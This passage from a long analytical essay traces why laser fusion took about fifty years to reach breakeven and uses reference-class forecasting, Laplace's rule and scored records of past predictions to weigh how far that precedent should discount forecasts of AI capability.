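Reviewers complained about the budget. In 1986 a committee asked for five years of stable funding, at about $155 million a year, to settle whether inertial fusion was feasible. Four years later the National Research Council found that funding had fallen well short of that level. The Princeton table, however, shows a cut of only about 6 per cent after inflation between 1986 and 1990. The council also blamed the division of the work among six laboratories pursuing different approaches.

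By the late 1980s, cost had become an obstacle to building an ignition laser. The 10 MJ laser that Livermore then thought it needed could have cost billions of dollars, when the laboratory's budget was about one billion a year. Nuckolls, then the laboratory's director, judged that the weapons programme would get more value from spending a billion dollars on nuclear tests. The project became affordable after Nova's results allowed a much smaller laser and advances in laser technology brought its expected price down to about a billion dollars.

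### Approving and building NIF

When the National Research Council backed an ignition laser in September 1990, it thought the government could decide on construction as early as 1994. Construction began in March 1997.

Politics caused part of this wait. When Nuckolls proposed NIF to the energy secretary, James Watkins, in May 1992, Watkins wanted all available money for the shrinking weapons complex and replied, "You should be ashamed!" Later that year Congress voted to suspend nuclear testing. Weapons scientists could now use NIF to get some of the data and training that tests had provided, and Watkins authorised the first formal step in January 1993, five days before leaving office. The weapons programme had drawn Nuckolls away from fusion in the 1960s, but its need for a partial substitute for testing became the reason to build NIF.

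Preparation took up the rest of the wait. Livermore built and tested a prototype of a single beam and ran the Nova experiments that the 1990 reviewers had wanted to see first, though not all of them succeeded. A 1997 review by the National Academies found that one of five goals for capsule physics could not be met on any existing laser, and that a change in the hohlraum design had undone some earlier successes. The 1997 reviewers still advised going ahead because they judged ignition likely, though not guaranteed.

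Construction then went badly over budget. GAO's 2000 audit set out how the plan had changed:

| Estimate | Project cost | Cost with supporting research | Completion (fiscal year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan, 1995 | $1.07 billion | $2.07 billion | 2002 |
| Revised plan, 1997 | $1.20 billion | $2.24 billion | 2004 |
| Energy Department, June 2000 | $2.12 billion | $3.26 billion | 2008 |
| GAO, June 2000 | $2.12 billion | $3.89 billion | 2008 |

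GAO blamed poor management at Livermore and weak oversight by the department. The original budget and its reserve for surprises were too small. The project manager had little experience with large projects and no control over the separate research that NIF depended on. Livermore's head of lasers assured Congress that all was well despite growing evidence of serious problems. Technical problems also played some part, since nobody yet knew how to make final lenses that could survive the beams.

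Livermore completed NIF in March 2009. GAO put the cost at $3.5 billion, with $2.2 billion spent on designing and building the facility and $1.3 billion on assembling and installing the lasers. Whether this counts as late depends, again, on the starting point. The Department of Energy's *Secretary's Improvement Award* (2017) praises the team for finishing under budget and three weeks early, measured against the revised plan. POGO (2009), a watchdog group, was "shocked" that the department had given the project an award for keeping to cost and schedule.

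Under its original plan, Livermore expected to finish NIF in 2002 and achieve ignition a year later. It finished the laser about seven years late, so with the same one-year gap, ignition should have come in 2010. Breakeven came at the end of 2022. Construction therefore accounts for roughly seven years of the 19-year delay, and the implosions for about twelve.

The main problem during those twelve years was that the implosions did not behave as the codes had predicted. Money was a smaller problem, since the laser existed and the first ignition campaign had a budget of about $2 billion, a quarter more than planned. Some of the time also went on unfinished building work, because NNSA had let Livermore postpone tasks such as the concrete doors that protect staff from radiation.

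We can divide the whole gap in the same way. For about 18 years, from September 1972 to September 1990, physicists were mainly finding out how large a laser they needed. For about the next 18½ years, until March 2009, the programme was mainly approving and building one. For about 14 years after that, until December 2022, physicists were mainly finding out how to make it work. The boundaries are crude, since research continued during construction and any such laser would have taken years to build. Still, unsolved physics was the main obstacle for roughly 32 of the fifty years. Quicker decisions and better management could have shortened the middle period by perhaps ten years, and more money might have sped up the learning in the first.

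### What carries over to another field

The forecasters' underlying mistake was to rely on a quantity that nobody had measured, even though the answer was very sensitive to it. The same mistake could occur in any field, and the length of the resulting delay depends on how quickly that field can make up the shortfall.

Suppose a forecast underestimates some required resource by a factor *F*, and the supply of that resource doubles every *T* years. The delay is then

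delay = *T* × log₂ *F*

The kilojoule figure, read as a requirement, was too low by a factor of about 2,000, or eleven doublings. The energy of Livermore's lasers rose from 10 kJ in 1977 to about 1,800 kJ in late 2013, doubling roughly every five years. At that rate, eleven doublings take a little over fifty years. If laser energy had doubled every year, they would have taken eleven years. The estimate matches the actual delay partly by coincidence, because NIF spent its last nine years before breakeven improving its implosions with only slightly more laser energy.

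The time between attempts matters as well. In *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022) recalls that people used to joke that electric rocket engines were thirty years away, as they do about fusion. Hundreds of spacecraft now use them. Turchi, who has worked on plasma physics for sixty years, thinks it helped that engineers could build and test new versions often. Fusion machines may be too large and expensive for that.

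Someone who found the same mistake in an AI forecast would have good reason to expect a delay, but would have to estimate its length from how fast AI developers can scale up and try again. The fifty-year delay in laser fusion came from the time it took to build large lasers, a moratorium on nuclear tests and a badly managed construction project.

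## How far one precedent should move a forecast

The argument's fourth premise is that one case like laser fusion justifies some discount on AI forecasts. This is true, but the discount is usually small. Someone who knows that five of ten similar forecasts came true, and then learns of one more miss, should lower the estimated chance of success by about four percentage points. If people mention the case only because it went so badly, the right reduction is close to zero. Laser fusion is more useful as an example of a particular mistake that forecasters can look for in AI claims.

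### Reference class forecasting

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a textbook on judgment for Israeli high schools. After about a year of weekly meetings, he asked each member to write down how long a finished draft would take. The answers ranged from eighteen months to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had done. Fox said that about 40 per cent had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years. Fox had already known this but had not used it in his own estimate. The team carried on, and the book took another eight years.

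*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) explains why people make this mistake. Planners concentrate on the project in front of them and neglect how similar projects turned out. Any one setback, such as a strike or a late delivery, may be unlikely, but many different setbacks could occur during a long project. If ten independent setbacks each have a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one is 65 per cent.

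Their remedy is to choose a reference class, find its average outcome, and move one's own estimate towards that average:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (own estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes, which is one if the predictions were perfect and zero if they were useless. In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when similar books average 4,000. If ρ is 0.6, the corrected estimate is 8,800.

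*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) blames over-optimistic forecasts on the "inside view", in which people base predictions on plans and scenarios. The "outside view" relies on the record of similar cases. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes the first use of this method in project management, for a planned tram line in Edinburgh, and compares cost data from seventy years of transport projects. Flyvbjerg attributes bad forecasts partly to optimism and partly to strategic misrepresentation, in which planners skew their figures for political reasons. The outside view can correct for both because it uses only outcomes, so there is no need to judge how sincere a forecast was when it came from a company like KMS, which needed investors.

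The method has spread widely, although Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, in *Reference class forecasting*, say that questions remain about its validity and limits. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures in the textbook story a fluke that "should not count as evidence" for the outside view, and argues for the method on general grounds instead. The same caution applies to the fifty-year wait for breakeven.

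### Which class an AI claim belongs to

Most cases belong to several classes, and Kahneman and Tversky describe choosing between them as a trade-off. A publisher could compare a new book with others by the same author, which are similar but few, or with all hardback novels, which are numerous but varied. For a new kind of product, past cases may differ so much that no comparison is meaningful.

A claim that an AI system will pass some test by 2028 is a forecast about computers, and it may also be a confident short-range forecast by the system's developers and a forecast of something nobody has done before. The laser fusion forecasts of the early 1970s fit the last two descriptions but not the first, so someone who thinks computing is a special case has a reason to exclude them as a precedent.

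In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo complains that people use the outside view's good reputation to support arguments with no data behind them. Some say "outside view" when they mean that a claim sounds like science fiction. Others mean that they are deferring to conventional wisdom, or adding a few years because things usually take longer than people expect. Kokotajlo quotes someone who argued that forecasters must use the outside view to predict the arrival of human-level AI because nobody has seen it happen. He thinks this is backwards, since the method works best when there are many past cases.

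Kokotajlo would keep reference classes but say "analogy" when the sample is small or the similarities are loose. By that standard, an argument from laser fusion alone is an analogy. Some reviewers of his essay objected that misuse is a poor reason to give up the term "outside view", and that arguing from patterns differs from arguing from mechanisms, but he stood by his advice. Whoever is right about the term, someone who cites the outside view on AI should be able to list the cases they are counting.

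### What studies of past forecasts found

Several researchers have scored large sets of old forecasts. Wise's *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976) covers predictions that Americans made about technology and its effects. Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) scores a list of innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely by the end of the twentieth century. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, by Fye and colleagues (2013), covers both short- and long-term forecasts. Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) covers forecasts of ten years or more, including some on subjects such as the economy and population. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) had ten US Army scientists score predictions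 that various writers had made in the 1990s, including some from a novel.

| Study | Forecasts scored | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions of 1890–1940 | Less than half fulfilled or on the way |
| Albright | 100, made in 1967 | Under 50% right and on time; about 80% in computers and communication |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | 38–39% right up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
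| Mullins | 423, at least ten years ahead | More accurate than uninformed guesses |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, for the year 2020 | Accuracy "quite high" |

The results differ partly because the researchers counted hits differently. Fye and colleagues, like Mullins, required the event to arrive no more than 30 per cent of the forecast period before or after the predicted date. An event forecast for ten years ahead had to arrive seven to thirteen years after the forecast, so one that arrived after five years counted as a miss. Kott and Perconti counted anything that existed by 2020 in any technologically developed country, even as a tested prototype, and allowed partial credit.

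Fye and colleagues counted early arrivals as failures, and early arrivals were common, so their hit rates are too low to use for setting a discount. Forecasts in their sample overestimated the time needed about as often as they underestimated it, and Mullins found the same over longer periods. If so, about half of the events that eventually happened had happened by the forecast date. Including events that never happened would lower that share.

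This contradicts the common belief that technology always arrives later than predicted. It also seems to differ from what happened to Kahneman's textbook team, perhaps because many published forecasters are describing a field, while KMS, like Kahneman's team, was promising to finish its own project. Mullins sorted forecasts by six attributes, including subject and method, but not by whether the forecaster was building the technology, the distinction that matters most here.

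Wise found that forecast accuracy was unrelated to specific expertise. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. The laser fusion physicists fit this pattern, as they were right that breakeven was possible but wrong about the date. A forecaster's own record may be a better guide than credentials. When Dan Luu scored individual futurists, he rated the physicist Michio Kaku's predictions 3 per cent accurate.

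Forecast accuracy varied widely by subject. Albright's figure for computers and communication was about 80 per cent, while every other field came in below about 50. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, and nothing in their data explained it. Someone who treats an AI claim as a computing forecast might therefore start from 80 per cent, and someone who treats it as a long-range technology forecast from 14. The two figures come from different scoring rules, but the choice of class still affects the starting estimate far more than including or excluding laser fusion does. The record of AI forecasts matches an AI claim more closely than either class.

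None of these numbers is very reliable. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* finds many limitations in every systematic study it identified. For example, Mullins could determine the outcomes of only 435 of 761 usable forecasts, and the rest may have had a different success rate.

### What one more miss adds

Laplace's rule of succession gives a simple way to work out how much one more case should count. Suppose a class of forecasts has a fixed but unknown hit rate and that, before seeing any results, one considers every rate from zero to 100 per cent equally likely. The estimated chance that the next forecast succeeds is then

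(hits + 1) / (cases + 2)

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021) explains the numbers added in the rule as two imaginary earlier cases, one success and one failure. These cases keep a short record from producing certainty, so after one miss the rule gives a one-in-three chance of success rather than zero.

| Record so far | Estimate | After one more miss |
|---|---|---|
| No cases | 0.50 | 0.33 |
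| 5 hits in 10 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 50 hits in 100 | 0.50 | 0.495 |

The top row describes someone who knows the outcome of only one technology forecast, the one for laser fusion. Few people are in that position. Someone who knows even ten cases should move their forecast by four points, and someone who knows a hundred should move it by half a point.

Someone who thinks laser fusion resembles AI unusually closely could give it extra weight. If they knew of five hits in ten and counted laser fusion as three misses, their estimate would fall from 0.50 to 0.40.

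KMS, the National Research Council and two successive plans for NIF all named dates that passed without breakeven, but these four misses should count for little more than one. The forecasts all concerned the same event, and whatever delayed breakeven made several of them fail together. Four misses and no hits would lower the estimate to one in six under Laplace's rule, which treats each case as an independent draw.

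### Famous failures and early arrivals

The figures in the table are also based on the false assumption that laser fusion entered the record by chance. People cite it because it took fifty years. Few people retell a forecast that came true on schedule, because it makes a dull story.

The effect of this selection is easy to calculate. Let *r* be the hit rate in the class, and suppose people are *k* times as likely to bring up a miss as a hit. The chance that a case they bring up is a miss is then

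k(1 − r) / (k(1 − r) + r)

Suppose a miss is *k* times as likely to be brought up as a hit. If *k* is one, the share of misses among the cases people bring up is the miss rate, and hearing of a miss is good evidence that this rate is high. If *k* is very large, as when someone goes looking for a miss, nearly every case brought up will be a miss whatever the hit rate, so the case shows only that misses happen. For someone with no other cases and Laplace's starting assumption, hearing of a miss lowers the estimated hit rate from 0.50 to 0.33 when *k* is one, to 0.44 when *k* is 10, and to 0.49 when *k* is 100.

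Anyone who wanted to argue the opposite, that breakthroughs come sooner than experts expect, could find precedents too. Wilbur Wright told a French audience in 1908 that he had said to his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903. The physicist Leo Szilard recalled that in 1939 Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a remote possibility and, when pressed, put the chance at ten per cent. Fermi's team produced one in December 1942.

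These stories are weaker evidence than KMS's dated report to its shareholders, because both depend on someone's memory after the event had made the remark striking. Fermi's estimate may not even have been a mistake, since an event with a ten per cent chance can still happen. But these stories are as good evidence as the popular story of laser fusion, so anyone who lets that story move a forecast should let these move it back.

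A better approach is to look at many inventions at once. Brian Potter used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to estimate when each of 166 inventions first became possible. The gap between that date and the actual invention was usually not very large, according to his results as quoted by (Roughly) Daily. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) gives the example of the aeroplane, which needed an engine that was powerful for its weight. Such an engine appeared around 1880, so powered flight was feasible from the late 1880s, about fifteen years before the Wrights flew.

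Laser fusion was not especially slow by this measure. No laser was large enough until Livermore completed NIF in 2009, and breakeven followed in under fourteen years. But the measure counts only from when the invention becomes feasible, so it leaves out the time taken to reach that point, which is what the forecasters of 1972 got wrong.

### Why fifty years is not a multiplier

The length of the laser fusion delay does not transfer directly to AI forecasts. In January 1972 *Newsweek* reported that breakeven was likely within about a year, but it took about fifty. Applying the same factor of fifty to AI would turn a five-year forecast into a 250-year one.

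The factor of fifty is the actual wait, which depended on the difficulties of laser fusion, divided by the predicted wait, which depended on the forecasters' optimism. If the forecasters had said five years, the factor would have been ten, with no change in the physics. Neither this factor nor those from other forecasts contain any information about AI. The factor was over 100 for KMS and 1.2 for the bet that Danny Hillis registered with the Long Now Foundation in 2010. Wilbur Wright expected fifty years and needed two, a factor of one twenty-fifth.

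Kahneman and Tversky suggest comparing unlike projects by a ratio, the percentage cost overrun, because a bridge and a computer system have little else in common. This requires collecting ratios from many projects and looking at their distribution, in which a ratio of fifty would be one extreme value. Kott and Perconti cite a series of forecasts made ten years ahead whose errors averaged three years in one direction and one year in the other, which gives ratios close to one.

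### A starting probability from past research goals

Davidson's report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy uses reference classes, rather than any single striking case, to estimate the chance that someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2036. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. The estimate is based only on how much effort people had put in, their lack of success so far, and the difficulty of comparable goals. It deliberately leaves out how capable AI systems were.

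Laplace's rule works badly for this purpose. If each year since the field's founding in 1956 counts as one failed attempt, the rule gives a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. But it gives the first attempt a 50 per cent chance, which implies the founders had a 91 per cent chance of success within ten years. Counting months instead of years as attempts raises that to 99 per cent, although nothing about the research has changed.

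Davidson therefore replaces the initial 50 per cent with a lower figure based on four classes:

- ambitious goals that a scientific field was explicitly pursuing
- transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020
- past inventions that transformed work and society
- notable mathematical conjectures

He considers the ambitious goals the most relevant. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years to achieve, but all were successes, so he allows for the failures missing from the list. He conservatively estimates a 25 per cent chance of AGI within a century of effort, or about one in 300 in the first year. Laser fusion would not stand out among these examples, because breakeven came about sixty years after Kidder's programme began.

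Past failure is also less informative when the initial estimate of the chance of success is low. If that estimate is one in 300 for the first year, the chance of success within the first 16 years is about 5 per cent. After 64 years of failure, the chance for the next 16 is still about 4 per cent. With Laplace's initial estimate of one in two, the same failures cut the 16-year chance from 94 per cent to 20 per cent. Forecasters who already expected a long wait therefore learn little from one, and an example of slow progress in another field should change their forecasts less than it changes other people's.

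The answer still depends on what counts as an attempt. Davidson's central figure rises from 4 per cent to 15 if he measures effort by the computing power used to develop AI instead of by years. He combines several versions to get about 8 per cent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18. A critic commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a summary of the method, rejects the whole approach, arguing that AGI has no clear-cut "first trial".

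Davidson's report came out in March 2021, before ChatGPT, and describes its result as a prior, a starting probability to update with other evidence, so it would be wrong to quote the 8 per cent as a forecast for today. The report is more useful as an example of how to use precedents, since readers can see which cases Davidson counted and change the weights if they disagree.

### Lowering, widening and checking

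A forecaster who takes laser fusion seriously as a precedent can assign a lower probability to an AI claim, widen the range of dates, or check the claim for the fault that made the fusion forecasts fail. These responses need different evidence and can have opposite effects, though people often treat them as the same.

Lowering the probability requires the record of a whole class of comparable projects. Suppose a laboratory expects to reach a milestone in two years, those projects took eight on average, and the correlation between predictions and outcomes is 0.5. Kahneman and Tversky's formula then gives a forecast of five years. A single case provides neither the average nor the correlation, so laser fusion alone cannot determine how much to lower the probability.

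A better reason to widen the range is that people generally make their ranges too narrow. Kahneman and Tversky report that when people give a range they are 98 per cent sure of, the true value typically falls outside it more than 25 per cent of the time. Their subjects did worse when they knew less. The true distance from New Delhi to Peking fell outside their ranges 28 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the nearly equal distance from London to Tel Aviv. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature did not have this problem, because they made the same kind of forecast repeatedly and soon learned the result. Someone forecasting a new AI capability has much less practice of that kind.

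Detailed knowledge of a case also justifies less precision than people expect. Under standard statistical assumptions, if ρ is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, the range for one case should be √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for its class. With a correlation of 0.4, the range is 92 per cent as wide, so the forecaster's knowledge of the case narrows it by only 8 per cent.

A forecaster can widen a range without expecting a later date. Suppose a laboratory gives a milestone a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2028, 50 per cent by 2030 and 90 per cent by 2032. A sceptic who widens this range evenly around 2030 would give the milestone less than a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2032, but more than a 10 per cent chance by 2028. Unlike the best-case kilojoule estimate, an AI forecast that starts from a central estimate could be wrong in either direction.

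Forecasters need only one well-understood failure to know what cause to check for, even though people picked the case for being dramatic. An investigator who finds the crack that brought down one aeroplane can inspect others for the same crack, however rare such crashes are. In laser fusion, the fault was that the energy required depended steeply on quantities that nobody had measured under the relevant conditions.

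Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 per cent of AI claims have this fault, and that 20 per cent of those come true by their date, compared with 60 per cent of the rest. An uninspected claim then has a 48 per cent chance of coming true by its date. Finding the fault lowers that chance to 20 per cent, and ruling it out raises the chance to 60 per cent. The 28-point drop is much larger than the four-point change from adding one miss to a record of ten.

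## How forecasts of AI capability have fared

Past AI forecasts are more direct evidence about an AI claim than laser fusion is, and their errors have changed direction. Researchers in the 1950s and 1960s expected human-level machines decades too early. Since about 2022, most forecasters have underestimated how well AI would do on tasks with a clear score. Lowering every AI forecast made between 2022 and 2025 would have made most of them less accurate, although it would have improved those of company leaders.

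### Early predictions

In August 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College and named its subject "artificial intelligence". They thought ten people working for two months could make "a significant advance" on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. People often cite this as the field's first bad forecast, but it is hard to score because readers could disagree about what counts as significant.

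Herbert Simon, who helped write some of the first AI programs, predicted in 1957 with his colleague Allen Newell that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Sixty-one years later they still can't, so the wait is already three times what he expected, about the same ratio as for the National Research Council's 1990 forecast of ignition.

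*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts alike most often put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, much as fusion is jokingly said to be always thirty years away. The experts contradicted one another, and their predictions looked much like those that had already failed.

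Allowing for delay would have improved every one of those predictions whose date has passed. But this is true for any event that hasn't happened yet, because every forecast of it has either missed or is still open. We can learn from such a record that people have been too early, but little about how much longer the wait will be. Forecasts of narrower milestones are more informative, because many of those milestones have now been reached.

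### Forecasts that someone has scored

In 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament, some as experts on the questions and others as superforecasters. As *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains, most superforecasters earned the title through their accuracy in earlier geopolitical tournaments. Three of the AI questions concerned scores on benchmarks, standard sets of test questions. A fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school pupils. AI did so in July 2025. The table shows the probability that each group gave to the actual outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

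| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| IMO gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. Their median forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 were too high, by a factor of 60 for the experts and 32 for the superforecasters. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Applying a standard discount to forecasts for all new technology would have made these more accurate but the AI forecasts less accurate.

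Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The institute warns that the rule did well partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

People who followed AI closely did better. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, so they were unusually bullish. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The last column shows how a sceptic who cut every forecast by a tenth would have done.

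| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Forecast cut by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.99, worse |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | 79.2%, better |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 55.8%, worse |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 54%, worse |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 36%, worse |

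Even this small discount would have helped with only one benchmark in five. Respondents expected three leading AI companies to have annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6 per cent did.

### Todd's scores

The widest comparison of forecasters is Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd, a writer on AI, had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, and some readers accused him of believing company hype. He reviewed 18 months of forecasts by superforecasters, the public, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. The forecasts covered benchmark scores, the length of task that AI could complete, company revenue, the use of AI at work and progress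 in mathematics.

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI researchers did better but still predicted slower progress than occurred, as did Todd. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though only slightly.

Several of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) describes an early round answered by 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. His forecasts were higher than most of the panel's, but AI reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. He also forecast a score of 23 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026. That was well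 above the panel's average, but AI had reached 53 per cent by the end of 2025.

Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts of AI progress were too slow. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often guessed halfway between the new trend and the old one because it was unclear whether the new one would last. He also misread how benchmark scores grow. If a score doubles at regular intervals, it takes as long to go from 2 to 4 per cent as from 10 to 20. Someone who sees it rise from 2 to 4 per cent and expects two more points in each interval will predict 12 per cent after four more intervals, but continued doubling would take it to 64.

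Todd scored his own forecasts, and his tally is informal. Three of those he made for the panel fell within the range he had given, and the other two were much too slow. He also thinks most people, including him, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. His revenue forecast for the end of 2026 may prove too high.

METR, a research organisation, rates AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take human experts. When LEAP's eighth survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the growth expected over eight months had appeared in 18 days.

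The same experts gave even odds that AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80 per cent success by 2030. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts METR's historical rate at about one doubling of task length every 210 days. At that rate, AI would reach eight hours in about February 2027. This estimate is rough because it applies a rate measured at 50 per cent success to an 80 per cent threshold, but the experts seem to have expected a sharp slowdown.

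Expectations of fast progress sometimes failed too. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought there were fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant AI completing eight-hour tasks with 50 per cent success by that August. Progress was faster than before, with task length doubling about every 135 days, but nowhere near that fast.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, tried to cover more ordinary work. In January 2026 she chose five tasks that she gave AI about an 80 per cent chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones at about 20 per cent. If she was well calibrated, about five of the ten should come true. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), on her blog Planned Obsolescence, scores them as of 13 August. AI had solved the hardest problem of the year's IMO, finished a Pokémon game about as fast as a ten-year-old might,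 and probably managed a simple story game. She also counted a publishable mathematics paper as achieved "in spirit". She knew of no AI that had organised a wedding. About four of the ten had therefore come true with more than four months left, which fits her probabilities fairly well. She reckons milestones were arriving 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted.

### The mathematics of 2026

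The largest miss in the other direction was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Todd reports a median answer of about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Todd says formal validation could take several years.

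The researchers expected a solution to take about thirty years. If the one found is correct, it took 21 months. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by December 2027 at only 7 per cent. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

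This case needs the same caution as laser fusion. The researchers answered questions about many milestones, and people now quote the 2054 figure because the result made it look absurd. Unlike the kilojoule estimate, the figure was also not a considered forecast by people working on the problem. Most respondents had probably never thought about the question before.

Still, the FrontierMath and IMO forecasts erred in the same direction, and some forecasters made them before anyone knew that mathematics would become the striking case. AI's progress in mathematics may not carry over to other work. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), an essay that discusses the autumn's results, warns that they do not by themselves show a self-sustaining acceleration in general intelligence.

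### Claims by company leaders

Todd's rule of thumb is that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, someone who assumed it would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

The record looks worse on AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades prominent public predictions about AI. By September 2026, its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five forecasts, and only one, an IMO gold medal by 2025, had come true. Three of the four misses came from people who run AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that agents would join the workforce. The fourth was the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's claim that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. Five hand-picked forecasts are weak evidence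 of the general hit rate, particularly when the site looks for the "loudest" ones.

The two assessments are compatible. If things promised within six months usually take between six and 18, most of the promises miss their date, but by no more than a year. Counting only hits and misses makes the leaders look unreliable, but a delay of up to a year matters little to someone planning a few years ahead. Hinton's claim missed by more, since radiologists are still at work five years after his date.

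*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario of rapid progress, describes AI taking over AI research in 2027. The team thought that year the most likely, but its members gave even odds of this happening by somewhat later dates. Readers often took the scenario as a prediction for 2027. Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts. At that pace, a development the scenario places a year ahead takes between 13 and 17 months.

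### What forecasters expect now

The AI Futures Project, the research group that published that scenario, now expects a large change within about a year. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast two milestones. The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which roughly means that an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than replace its AI with the best human research team in the world. Every author thinks this will probably happen in 2027. The second is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks. They give it a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

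In the spring, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported much later dates for AGI, using its own definition. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the LEAP panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

| | SAR | TED-AI | LEAP's AGI |
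|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | AI research | Virtually all tasks | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Standard | Preferred to the best human team | Better than top experts | Better than 90th-percentile professionals, at 2025 levels |
| Sale and cost | No condition | No condition | On sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |
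| Who decides | An AI company's hypothetical choice | The forecasters' definition | More than half of the panel |
| Forecast | Probably in 2027 | 35–65% before 2028 | Median of 2050 or 2047, if before 2100 |

The years 2050 and 2047 leave out the one-in-five chance that the panel does not agree this century. When that chance is included, the experts' forecast gives about a 20 per cent chance of agreement by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050. If the panel does agree this century, they put the chance that it does so by 2065 at 75 per cent, so the overall chance would reach 50 per cent in the late 2050s.

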